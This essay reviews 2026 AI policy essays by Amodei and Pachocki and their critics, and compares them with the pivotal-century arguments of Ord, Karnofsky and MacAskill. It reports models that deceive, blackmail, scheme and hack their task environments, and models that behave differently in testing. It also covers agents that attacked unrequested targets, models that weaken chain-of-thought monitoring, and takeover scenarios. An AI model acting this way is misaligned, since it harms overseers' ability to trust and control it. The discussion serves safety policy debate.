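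Amodei starts from the same definition of powerful AI that he used in 2024. He asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world around 2027. They take ten actions for every one that anybody else takes. At that rate, a government that needs a month to agree on a response gives the new country the equivalent of ten months to prepare. Amodei thinks a national security adviser should worry about five things:

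- **Autonomy.** The country might have hostile aims of its own and be able to dominate the world.
- **Misuse for destruction.** If its people follow anyone's orders, terrorists could use them to do far more damage than they could alone.
- **Misuse for seizing power.** A dictator or a company might control the country and use it to overpower everyone else.
- **Economic disruption.** Even a peaceful country of geniuses could cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth.
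- **Indirect effects.** So much new technology could arrive so quickly that it destabilizes societies.

Only the autonomy risk is mainly about an AI that disobeys. An AI that always does what its owner wants would suit a dictator, so making AI obedient could make it easier to seize power. Altman's proposal to align AI with humanity as a whole avoids this problem in theory, but whoever trains the system still has to decide what humanity wants.

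Amodei rejects two opposite views about AI autonomy. One is that AI can't turn on people, because companies train it to follow instructions and it has no more reason to rebel than a robot vacuum cleaner. He answers that researchers have already seen models flatter, deceive, blackmail, scheme, and cheat on tasks by hacking the software around them. He says training a model is more like growing something than building it, and many things can go wrong in the process.

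The opposite view is that disaster is inevitable. The usual argument for it is at least 20 years old and goes roughly like this:

1. Developers train a model to reach many different goals, such as writing an app or designing a drug.
2. Gaining power helps with nearly all of those goals.
3. The model therefore learns to seek power in general.
4. Once it is capable enough, it seeks power over the real world, at humanity's expense.

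Amodei considers this a vague argument that people have mistaken for a proof. It assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal with perfect consistency, but Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters, or "personas", from the text they learn from. Later training seems to select among these personas more than it gives the model a new goal. He also says that people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often neat theories about its behavior turn out to be wrong.

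His own worry requires fewer assumptions. Models develop strange behaviors for many reasons, some of those behaviors will be persistent and destructive, and a capable enough model could do enormous harm. It might imitate the AI rebellions in science fiction, decide that humans deserve to die because they eat animals, or conclude that it is in a video game and has to defeat the other players. Developers might miss the problem because models can behave differently in testing than in use. His argument is harder to refute than the one from power-seeking because it doesn't depend on any single scenario, but its probability is also harder to estimate.

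Given those dangers, Amodei asked lawmakers for surprisingly little in January. He wanted voluntary action by companies, plus laws as simple and light as possible. He argued that regulation can destroy economic value, often backfires when technology changes quickly, and coerces people who doubt the risks and might be right. He also blamed some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 for demanding extreme measures without enough evidence, which he thinks provoked a backlash. In his view, limited rules would give lawmakers time to find out whether stronger ones were justified.

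An article in Lawfare urged legislators to match this humility and quoted his view that an honest search could also "turn up evidence of a lack of danger". Waiting for evidence works only if clear warning signs come well before a catastrophe and lawmakers respond to them quickly.

### From limited rules to slower progress

Amodei asked for more in each of his next three essays:

| 2026 | Essay | What he asked for | What he said had changed |
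|---|---|---|---|
| January | *The Adolescence of Technology* | Voluntary safety work and limited laws | AI was closer to real danger than in 2023 |
| June | *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Mandatory outside tests, and government power to block a release | Models had become a serious threat to cybersecurity |
| September | *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Slower growth in AI capabilities | AI was speeding up its own development, and agents had caused a serious incident |
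| November | *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* | A federal law built on five principles | AI was surpassing people in one field after another |

By June Amodei thought the evidence had arrived, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that AI could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security through cyberattacks. Until then the company had mainly supported transparency laws, which require AI developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei now wanted governments to treat frontier models like airplanes, with qualified outsiders testing every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

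He defended his earlier restraint with an example from Anthropic. When the company wrote fixed safety requirements for its future models, requirements that hardly mattered could take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list. A company can rewrite its own policy in a week, but a badly aimed law may last for years. He also rejected the view, popular in the industry, that AI has a public relations problem and needs better marketing, writing that people are worried because the risks are real.

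In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The statement's central complaint was that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Amodei signed, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that pacing was in everyone's interest.

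The signers acknowledged that no lab could risk slowing down alone. The Axios headline compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Every lab might prefer that they all slow down rather than all race. But racing keeps a lab from falling behind if the others race and puts it ahead if they slow down, so racing looks better either way. Amodei's company has said that a pause by one lab would change which lab leads and achieve little else. Labs can get around this problem by promising to slow down only if the others do, as long as each can check that the others are keeping their word.

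### Why Amodei changed his mind

In September Amodei wrote that investing in safety was no longer enough, and that companies had to improve their models more slowly. One of his two reasons was that AI-driven research could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control AI. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

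That forecast assumes that the agents would be more capable but no better aligned. It may be too pessimistic, since companies keep working on alignment too. But it explains what he means by pacing, which is to give alignment time to catch up. Companies would go on training models while taking longer to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. The evaluators check that the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
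2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China, as far as they can verify compliance.

Antitrust law is an obstacle to the agreement among labs, because competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. A Lawfare article argues that uncertainty about the law already discourages labs from cooperating on safety. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government help.

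The global step is harder still. In June, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips and deny them to adversaries. The Toda Peace Institute replied that a single coalition is too narrow for risks on the scale he describes, and wanted the United Nations to work alongside regional organizations. His September plan moves partly in that direction, but he still supports the export controls, so he is asking China to accept limits on its AI while the United States tries to keep it from buying the best chips.

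Amodei says the pause that others called for in 2023 made little sense then because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of the day couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception. Studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can misbehave in ways that researchers could learn a lot from. He believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

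This is a reasonable argument about laboratory research, but a pause can also give governments time. In June Amodei complained that Congress can take several years to act, and in September he listed public debate among the benefits of pacing. Lawmakers who had started in 2023 would have had three more years. His best answer is that they would have spent those years writing rules for the wrong risks, as Anthropic did in its own policy.

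In November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing of the frontier as a whole

He wanted a federal law to set minimum requirements that states could add to. Companies that obeyed it would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

### "An Alien Mind"

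Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, came to a similar conclusion six days before Amodei's September essay. In *An Alien Mind*, published in his own name on OpenAI's website, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs had a shared set of safety standards, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

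His reasons are more technical than Amodei's. He separates goal alignment, where an AI tries to do its task, from value alignment, where it acts decently even when its instructions are unclear or its situation is new. An AI with good values would also behave the same way whether or not it thought anyone was watching. Training can cover only some situations, and as models get smarter, they encounter more that it didn't cover. Researchers have no satisfactory theory of what a model will do in these new situations.

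Pachocki describes two main ways to train for alignment, and a weakness in each. Developers can reward good behavior, which works well on average but can fail in unfamiliar situations. They can also steer a model toward the well-behaved characters it learned from human writing, but if they then train it hard enough on very difficult goals, it may learn to use decent-sounding reasoning to justify whatever gets results. He thinks this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model.

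Amodei's reply to the pessimists relies partly on the humanlike personas that models inherit. If Pachocki is right, a model might start with a decent persona and lose it during the training that makes it more capable.

Since training is unreliable, OpenAI has depended on checking models, mainly through chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The company tries not to reward or punish that reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reports that the method is getting less reliable because models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers do have to supervise, are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down.

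He also gives the strongest argument he knows for continuing to train smarter models quickly. Other people's AI will threaten computer systems and perhaps help create new diseases, so defenders will need powerful, aligned AI of their own. He accepts this argument but says it mustn't become an excuse for recklessness. The argument also depends on the alignment he says is still missing, since a company can't safely put an AI it doesn't trust in control of a power grid's security.

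Pachocki argues for a slowdown, but he also writes that OpenAI focuses on recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, points out that on the day Pachocki called for a slowdown, OpenAI reported 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. Calling for a slowdown while pursuing self-improvement is consistent if OpenAI would slow down only together with its rivals. But Pachocki also promises that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own "as needed", which leaves the company to decide when that is necessary.

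Huxiu's Chinese commentary *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (roughly, "We mustn't be frightened by Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes", 2026) goes further and says his argument defeats itself. He admits that researchers can't fully understand or reliably monitor their models, yet he wants to build an automated AI researcher to help solve alignment, and that researcher might be just as hard to understand.

Pachocki's partial answer is that past advances in alignment came out of general progress in AI. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, became possible only once models could reason in words. That is a good reason to think more capable models would help, but people would still need a way to check their work. Checking a claim about how an AI will behave in untested situations is much harder than checking a mathematical proof, which people can often do even when they couldn't have found the proof themselves.

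Huxiu also objects to Pachocki's description of AI as something grown more than designed. It argues that people choose the data and the training objective and can stop the training, so a system that is hard to interpret isn't necessarily impossible to control. This is true, but Pachocki claims that present methods aren't good enough for the present speed of progress, not that control is impossible.

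### Critics who think pacing is too weak

At first, other industry leaders sounded supportive. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and that Altman told employees OpenAI was considering slowing down. The company had just delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards.

In November Anthropic specified how long it would delay some of its work, and critics considered the delays very short. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future AI more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, which Lotz (2026) treated as the main news in *Anthropic CEO reveals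 training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he thought Amodei was suggesting slowing to about 50 km/h, though he considered stopping the only safe choice. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85.

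His 85 is about right if a new generation of models takes eight months, but a fixed wait matters more as development speeds up. If building a generation takes *T* days and the wait is *w* days, then

generations per year = 365 / (*T* + *w*)

| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 days | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 3.7 |

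A 90-day wait would therefore limit a lab to about four generations a year, however fast its AI could do research, and so slow recursive self-improvement, as Amodei intends. The table shows the largest effect the waits could have. The actual effect could be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model during a wait and a lab could respond by making fewer, bigger jumps.

Häggström supposes that six more generations might come between the start of recursive self-improvement and extremely powerful AI. With a wait of 60 to 90 days for each generation, the proposed law could give researchers 12 to 18 months in total, roughly the low end of the "extra year or two" that Amodei asked for in September. Anthropic's own commitment, with waits of 14 days, would give them 84 days. Amodei calls the commitment a first small step and an experiment.

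He still rejects stopping or pausing altogether because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits would be lost or delayed, and he believes companies can build AI safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop. He says the opposing view treats building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, whereas he thinks the odds depend on how carefully people build it.

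Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that care matters a lot, but says Amodei asserts, more than argues, that it can make the risks very small. He also doubts Amodei's "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices and its rivals copy them. Amodei says this works partly through recruiting. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become more interested in it.

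Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low, and that by racing to stay ahead the company makes everyone else race too. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company in second place can also set an example, though a weaker one. Anthropic's lead therefore makes the world safer only if its rivals copy its caution more than they try to match its speed. Amodei's recruiting stories are evidence that rivals copy some of the caution, but not evidence of which effect is larger.

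### Critics who think it is unneeded or self-serving

The AI Daily Brief reports that critics called the July statement regulatory capture and virtue signaling, said it was naive about China, and asked why an industry wanted Washington to stop work that it could stop itself. The newsletter saw merit in all of these complaints. The prisoner's dilemma partly answers the last one, because a lab that stopped alone would mostly hand its lead to someone else. But it doesn't explain why labs couldn't take smaller steps on their own, as Anthropic later did.

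Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but says his proposals all benefit Anthropic. His most useful objection is to Amodei's comparison of the outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Those supervisors have influence because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf thinks evaluators without that backing would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain Enron.

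He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earned a fifth of that, they would soon apply for jobs at the company they were checking. If they earned the same, the money would probably come from people with a stake in the company's success.

Amodei has answered the point about legal force. In September he called on governments to require evaluators at other frontier labs, and in November he made such evaluators one of his five principles for legislation. His request in June for government power to block releases also weakens Karpf's claim that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. The problem of pay is harder to solve. A public agency could make the evaluators more independent by hiring them and charging the labs, but it would still struggle to match the labs' pay.

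Amodei wants liability as well as regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees with him, though some people think that liability alone would make companies careful enough. Liability works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for. A firm worth $500 billion can't pay for $2 trillion in damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the worst disasters.

Huxiu's writer objects that slowing down would keep the countries and companies that are behind from ever catching up, and that international standards and audits would write the leaders' advantage into law. Amodei does want to preserve the United States' lead. In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work without sacrificing it, and he wants export controls to hold China back in the meantime. Chinese officials therefore have good reason to distrust the terms, even if they share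 his fears about the technology. They may find it easier to accept the incident-reporting hotline with the White House that Amodei welcomed in November, since it doesn't require either country to slow down.

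## How the essays differ from the argument that this century is pivotal

When Amodei and Pachocki ask for slower progress, they are mostly thinking about the next few years. The pivotal-century thesis is an older argument for care, based on how AI could determine the rest of history. A person can accept either the thesis or the abundance essays without the other, though they have so much in common that readers can easily mistake them for a single argument.

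Philosophers and grantmakers developed the thesis that this century is pivotal before ChatGPT existed. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, in 2020. The forum post *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reproduces the book's pages on AI. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, followed in 2021 with *The "most important century" blog post series* on Cold Takes. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse updated the argument to account for language models in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

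### From automated research to lasting choices

The three texts emphasize different things, but together they make an argument with four steps:

1. AI will probably be able to do most scientific and technical research, perhaps quite soon.
2. Technology would then advance far faster than it does now.
3. Some of the results could last for an extremely long time, or forever.
4. People alive today can influence those results, so their choices carry unusual weight.

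Karnofsky calls the AI in the first step PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". In 2021 he thought it more likely than not that someone would develop it this century. Four years later, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected AI to match the whole human research effort within two decades, and possibly within one.

Karnofsky supports the second step with a theory of economic history. For most of the past, more food supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more food. In his illustration, eight people have eight ideas, each of which raises the food supply by half, so food for eight becomes food for 205. This loop stopped about two hundred years ago, because extra wealth began to make people richer instead of more numerous. AI could restart it, since a company can turn wealth directly into more AI researchers.

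MacAskill and Moorhouse quantify the same idea. They calculate that making a century of progress in a decade would take a 600-fold increase in research effort, or nearly a doubling every year. In their conservative scenario, AI's research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches the human effort, which comes to about ten million-fold over the decade. They then raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and the projected growth is still a thousand times larger. But that allowance is a guess, and if experiments set a hard limit on progress in some field, more thinking wouldn't overcome it.

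The third step separates the thesis from an ordinary forecast of fast growth. Karnofsky's *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"* (2021) describes a civilization that spreads across the galaxy and keeps the same values for billions of years. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe ways this could start on Earth. Dictators today depend on soldiers and officials who might abandon them. A dictator with AI soldiers and officials could train them to stay loyal and copy them exactly.

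This is the most speculative part of the argument, because no government has lasted even a tiny fraction of that time. Ord's argument requires less speculation about permanence, since extinction is permanent. He argues that people, unlike chimpanzees, control their own future because they are more intelligent. If they build something smarter still, they will need a very good plan to stay in control.

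Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI with the wrong aims at about one in ten. He starts from a one-in-two chance that AI will outperform people at almost every task this century, so his figures imply roughly a one-in-five chance of catastrophe if it does. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the numbers show only the right order of magnitude. He thinks that even someone who put the risk from AI at one in a hundred should treat it as a global priority.

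Ord's reasons for worrying about AI have changed since *The Precipice*, which gives a version of the power-seeking argument that Amodei considers vague. In *The Precipice Revisited*, written about four years later, Ord says the argument doesn't directly apply to language models, which aren't agents by nature and were trained on an enormous amount of text about human values. The difficulty now is making them care about those values. He also noted that developers could turn language models into agents. By 2026 they had done so on a large scale, which makes his update less reassuring.

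MacAskill and Moorhouse defend the fourth step against the objection that people need to prepare only for alignment, because an aligned superintelligence could solve everything else. They answer that some problems will arrive too early for it to solve. Someone could use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control the more capable AI that might have undone the damage. Treaties and new institutions also take years to negotiate, however good the AI's advice.

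### The same century in a decade?

Amodei's "compressed 21st century" is a forecast about biology and medicine, while MacAskill and Moorhouse's similar-sounding "century in a decade" averages over all technology. They quote his phrase about a country of geniuses, but their forecast could come true even if his failed. They say a century of progress could happen even if medicine made none, provided that fields such as mathematics and computer science advanced quickly enough, and they name drug development as an area where slow experiments would hold AI back.

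Amodei considers how many diseases people could cure with such rapid progress, while MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how anyone would govern during it. They imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years, so three months would separate the start of the Manhattan Project from the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours.

In a more realistic version of MacAskill and Moorhouse's thought experiment, technology speeds up while people don't, as if everyone had lived through the actual century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Amodei recognizes that laws and habits change slowly, but in his essay this mainly delays the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider it a danger in itself, because people would have to make decisions that are hard to reverse before they understood them.

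The two camps have influenced each other for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In the acknowledgements to his series, Karnofsky names Dario Amodei as one of three people who shaped much of his thinking. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and the president of Anthropic, and according to the podcast notes for *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)*, he now works on the company's safety policy. If both camps are wrong about how fast AI can speed up research, they may well have made the same mistake.

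### Where the arguments part

| Point of comparison | Altman's and Amodei's essays on abundance | The pivotal-century texts |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | The 2030s, or the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives | Up to billions of years |
| Whose welfare counts | Mainly people alive in the next few decades | Everyone who may ever live, perhaps including digital minds |
| Default outcome | Good, if people solve the safety problems | Uncertain, with a real chance of permanent disaster |
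| What people can still change | How soon the benefits come and who gets them; for Amodei, above all the risks | Who or what ends up in control, and which values last |
| What readers should do | Build infrastructure, share the gains and have something to hope for | Prepare early and avoid mistakes that nobody can undo |

How far ahead a writer looks is a separate matter from how soon he expects advanced AI. Ord is concerned with hundreds of millions of years, yet in 2020 he wrote that even those who urged caution expected AGI to be decades away. Altman and Amodei write about a much shorter period but expect advanced AI much sooner. If they are right about the timing, Ord's argument becomes more urgent, because people have less time to learn how to keep AI under control.

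Amodei's subjects, from health to work, all concern human beings. MacAskill and Moorhouse also ask what people would owe to AI systems that turned out to be conscious. Nobody knows how to tell whether they are, and companies would have a financial reason to train them to deny being conscious. Cheap intelligence means an enormous number of AI copies working without pay, and if those copies could suffer, a world of abundance for people might be bad for most of the minds in it.

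The writers disagree less about the default outcome. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six, so he thinks we will probably avoid one. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't predict disaster either, though they think many of the challenges won't go well unless people prepare. Karnofsky is the least willing to guess. In *The Most Important Century*, he says it is "very unclear" whether the transition would be good or bad. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he compares the world to a rocket that has just taken off and says "nobody knows where it's going".

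Altman is more confident that the future will be good by default, while for Amodei that depends on the risks. In the opening paragraph of *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei calls the risks "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future, which suggests that a good future follows once people avoid them. MacAskill and Moorhouse's longer list of problems is a good reason to doubt this. A world could avoid AI takeover and engineered plagues and still leave almost all its wealth to a few owners, or treat its digital minds terribly.

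The advice to readers differs most in tone. Altman wants people to build more. Karnofsky says the right reaction to a possible billion-dollar company is "Woohoo", while the idea that this is the most important century should make people want to sit down and perhaps vomit. He issues a "Call to Vigilance" instead of a call to action, because many possible actions might make matters worse. He suggests taking steps that seem good in almost any scenario and otherwise getting into a better position to act later.

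Ord wants due caution but explicitly rejects abandoning AI, which could protect people from other risks and make the long-run future brighter than it could otherwise be. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the most specific proposals. They want rules to keep any small group from seizing power, AI tools that help officials reason well, and early agreements about space and digital minds. They would also like to slow the fastest period of change, which is close to the "pacing" Amodei now asks for.

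### Why Amodei usually writes about risk

Amodei begins *Machines of Loving Grace* by explaining why he and Anthropic had said so little about the benefits of AI. His first reason is to "maximize leverage". AI and many of its benefits are driven by powerful market forces and seem inevitable to him, unless the risks "derail everything". But he says the risks are "not predetermined" and people can do a lot to change how likely they are.

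An example illustrates the pivotal-century argument about where to put effort. If companies have a 99% chance of developing a certain cancer drug without any campaign for it, even the best campaign can add only one percentage point. If the chance of losing control of AI is 10% and good research could halve it, the research could lower that risk by five points, and the drug also depends on keeping control of AI.

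The reasoning is sound where the benefits are inevitable, but Amodei says only that "many (not all)" of them are. Patients in rich countries will pay for a cancer drug, but nobody has the same incentive to develop an antibiotic that doctors must use sparingly, or to bring 20% growth to sub-Saharan Africa, which Amodei says won't happen by default. People's choices could make a large difference in these cases, so by his own reasoning people should work on benefits as well as risks. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise list abundance among the challenges because it "isn't guaranteed".

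The claim of inevitability also limits the credit any one AI company can take for future cures. If market forces would produce them anyway, the company's rivals would have done most of the work without it.

Amodei also says little because of how such writing comes across. He doesn't want to sound like a propagandist or a prophet, and says it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", or promoting what one profits from. He avoids the "sci-fi" tone of people who write about uploaded minds and space exploration because he thinks it makes readers take the subject less seriously. Karnofsky admits that his thesis has a "wacky, sci-fi feel" but discusses those things anyway, and a civilization of digital people spreading through the galaxy is a large part of his case that this century's effects could be permanent. Amodei doesn't deny that such things are possible, but his essay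 is easier to believe partly because it doesn't try to argue for them.

If the benefits are mostly inevitable and effort matters mainly for the risks, an essay on benefits needs another purpose. Amodei answers that people need a future to fight for, one in which everyone is better off and which could "rally people to rise above their squabbles". Fear motivates people too, he writes, but "we need hope as well". He also believes that a concrete picture advances the discussion more than a heavily hedged one, and he offers his essay as a starting point for a group of experts to improve on.

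Such a group could fill a gap. MacAskill has said that although he is a moral philosopher, he has no clue what a good society after advanced AI would look like.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that hope might encourage cooperation as well as raise morale. The United States and China could agree to share the gains from superintelligence before anyone knows who will win the race to build it. For either country, a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources should be worth more than a 20% chance of getting everything, because the first fifth would provide most of what its people want. This deal looks better as the expected total grows. Leaders who expected enormous abundance might therefore care less about beating each other and more about avoiding a disaster that would leave both countries with nothing.

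But a vivid description of AI's benefits can also encourage people to race for them. Ord writes that in 2023 a race among a few AI labs became one among the world's largest companies. A company or government that expects to win and keep everything has little reason to settle for a share. An essay on benefits is more likely to encourage cooperation if it explains how rivals would divide the gains and why each could trust the others to do so. *Machines of Loving Grace* says much more about what AI could produce than about these questions.

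### MacAskill's doubts about the hinge of history

MacAskill has also written one of the most careful arguments against the pivotal-century thesis, the 2019 forum post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* There he distinguished the thesis from longtermism, the view that the effects of people's actions on the very distant future matter most. A longtermist can believe that the best opportunities to help the future will come later.

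MacAskill (2020) developed the idea in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*. He calls a time influential if people can do a lot of expected good by spending a given amount of money or effort directly instead of investing it for later. He doubts the thesis that people today are among the most influential who will ever live, in a civilization that goes on to include an astronomical number of people.

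He begins with how unlikely this is before one looks at any evidence. If 100 trillion people will live in total, the chance that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential is

10⁶ / 10¹⁴ = 1 in 100 million

Raising that to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. He says a well-run medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance gives a factor of about three. The arguments about superintelligence are informal and concern events that haven't happened yet. When they seem to show that we live at the most important moment ever, he thinks it's more likely that we have made a mistake. People notice what is happening around them more than what may happen later, and those who want action on extinction have a reason to find the danger convincing.

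His other argument is that people have become better at doing good as they have learned more. In 1600 an educated European believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was natural, so an attempt to improve the distant future would probably have gone badly. Future people may look back on us in the same way. It could therefore be better to invest money now and let them decide how to use it. At a 5% return, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years.

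Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that the tiny starting probability comes from how MacAskill words the claim. MacAskill assumes that humanity survives and spreads, whereas for people like Ord the present matters because it might not. Mogensen supposes a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people then alive were the last generation. Counting only people alive now or later, that possibility alone gives a starting probability of at least

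0.1 × 10⁶ / (7.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 1 in 77,000

The evidence needed to raise the probability to one in ten falls from a factor of ten million to about 8,600. That is still a lot, and the starting probability is higher because extinction would leave nobody later to be more influential. But the drop shows that the conclusion depends heavily on how one treats the chance of extinction.

Mogensen also finds the distinction between spending and investing unclear. MacAskill counts time spent persuading people to become altruists as investment, but seems to count changing a society's values as direct spending. Only direct spending counts toward how influential a time is, so if both activities were direct spending, people in 1600 might have been more influential than MacAskill allows.

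These doubts have little bearing on the central claims of the abundance essays. A prediction that AI will prevent most cancer in the 2030s doesn't rank that decade against every other, so it is no less likely if trillions of people may live later. Altman comes closer to such a ranking in *The Intelligence Age*, where he suggests that the invention of AI may be the most consequential fact of history so far. But he compares it only with the past, which is a far weaker claim than the one MacAskill rejects.

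His suspicion of exciting conclusions also applies to these essays. Technology executives also notice their own era more than others and have conclusions they would like to be true. Their forecasts need less extraordinary evidence than the claim that this is the most pivotal time in history, but they rest on similarly informal arguments.

The abundance essays may strengthen the case that MacAskill doubts. He considers unusually fast progress the best argument that the present is influential, because such progress can't last. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, its output per atom in the galaxy would be 10¹⁹ times today's entire world output. People who live during a short burst of growth are more likely to be alive when whichever technology decides the future arrives, and a century of progress in a decade would be a far more extreme burst. This still wouldn't show that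 the decisive moment comes in this century rather than one of the next few.

By 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse were urging people to prepare immediately. This doesn't contradict MacAskill's earlier paper, since they don't say that this is the most influential time ever. They think some opportunities will close soon, which is a reason to use those now and leave other decisions to people who know more. For example, they suggest an agreement not to send settlers beyond the solar system until society has had time to think it over, perhaps with advice from AI.

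### Abundance without a unique century

*Why this isn't the most important century* argues, against Karnofsky, that profound technologies could arrive soon without making this century the most important of all. The cures Amodei describes could likewise transform billions of lives and still leave later generations free to make the largest decisions, such as who settles other stars and under what rules.

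Amodei's view of the benefits provides another reason. If market forces will bring them whatever people do, living when they arrive would be very lucky but wouldn't give anyone much influence. MacAskill defines a time's influence by what people can change, and an inevitable cure would change the world regardless of their choices.

Someone can also accept the pivotal-century thesis and reject the prediction of abundance. They might expect AI to leave a dictator in permanent control, or to wipe people out before it cures any diseases. They would agree with Karnofsky about the stakes but disagree with most of what Altman predicts.

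The 20th century shows that great improvement and permanent influence don't always go together. Penicillin and high-yield crops helped an enormous number of people, but they didn't determine what people in the year 10,000 will value or who will govern them. Nuclear weapons produced no abundance, but they might have come much closer to determining whether anyone would be alive then.

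## Models that weigh faster benefits against extinction risk

The benefits of hurrying, such as earlier cures, can be weighed against the risk of extinction once someone states how much good AI would do each year, how far a delay would lower the risk, and which people count. The abundance essays don't state these things, but a few economists and philosophers have tried to.

### What a year of delay costs

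About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Suppose AI would have saved all of them. A year's delay then costs 60 million lives. If the delay also lowers the chance of extinction by Δ, it saves 8 billion × Δ lives on average, so it breaks even for people now alive when

Δ = 60 million / 8 billion = 0.75 percentage points

Waiting a year is better for them if it cuts the extinction risk by more than that. Waiting two years is better if it cuts the risk by more than about 1.5 percentage points.

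This calculation assumes that AI would prevent every death, that all lives count equally, and that nothing else changes during the year. Other assumptions move the threshold:

- If AI would prevent only half of deaths, it falls to 0.375 points.
- If AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone, the people who die during the delay would have had only an 80% chance of being saved, and the threshold is about 0.6 points.
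- If the people AI saves would gain ten years each, while extinction would take 40 years from the average person, the threshold is 0.19 points.
- If the world runs a 0.1% risk each year of some other catastrophe that AI would have prevented, the threshold rises to about 0.85 points.

Even if slow clinical trials mean that every cure reaches patients seven years after the AI arrives, delaying the AI by a year still delays every cure by a year.

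### Counting future people

Extinction would also prevent anyone from living later. If *F* future people count as much as people alive today, the threshold becomes 60 million / (8 billion + *F*):

| Future people who count | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 percentage points |
| 100 billion | 0.056 points |
| 10 trillion | 0.0006 points |
| 100 trillion | 0.00006 points |

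Even someone who values future people less than people alive today can end up far down this table. Giving each of 100 trillion future people a thousandth of the weight of someone alive today has the same effect as counting 100 billion of them fully.

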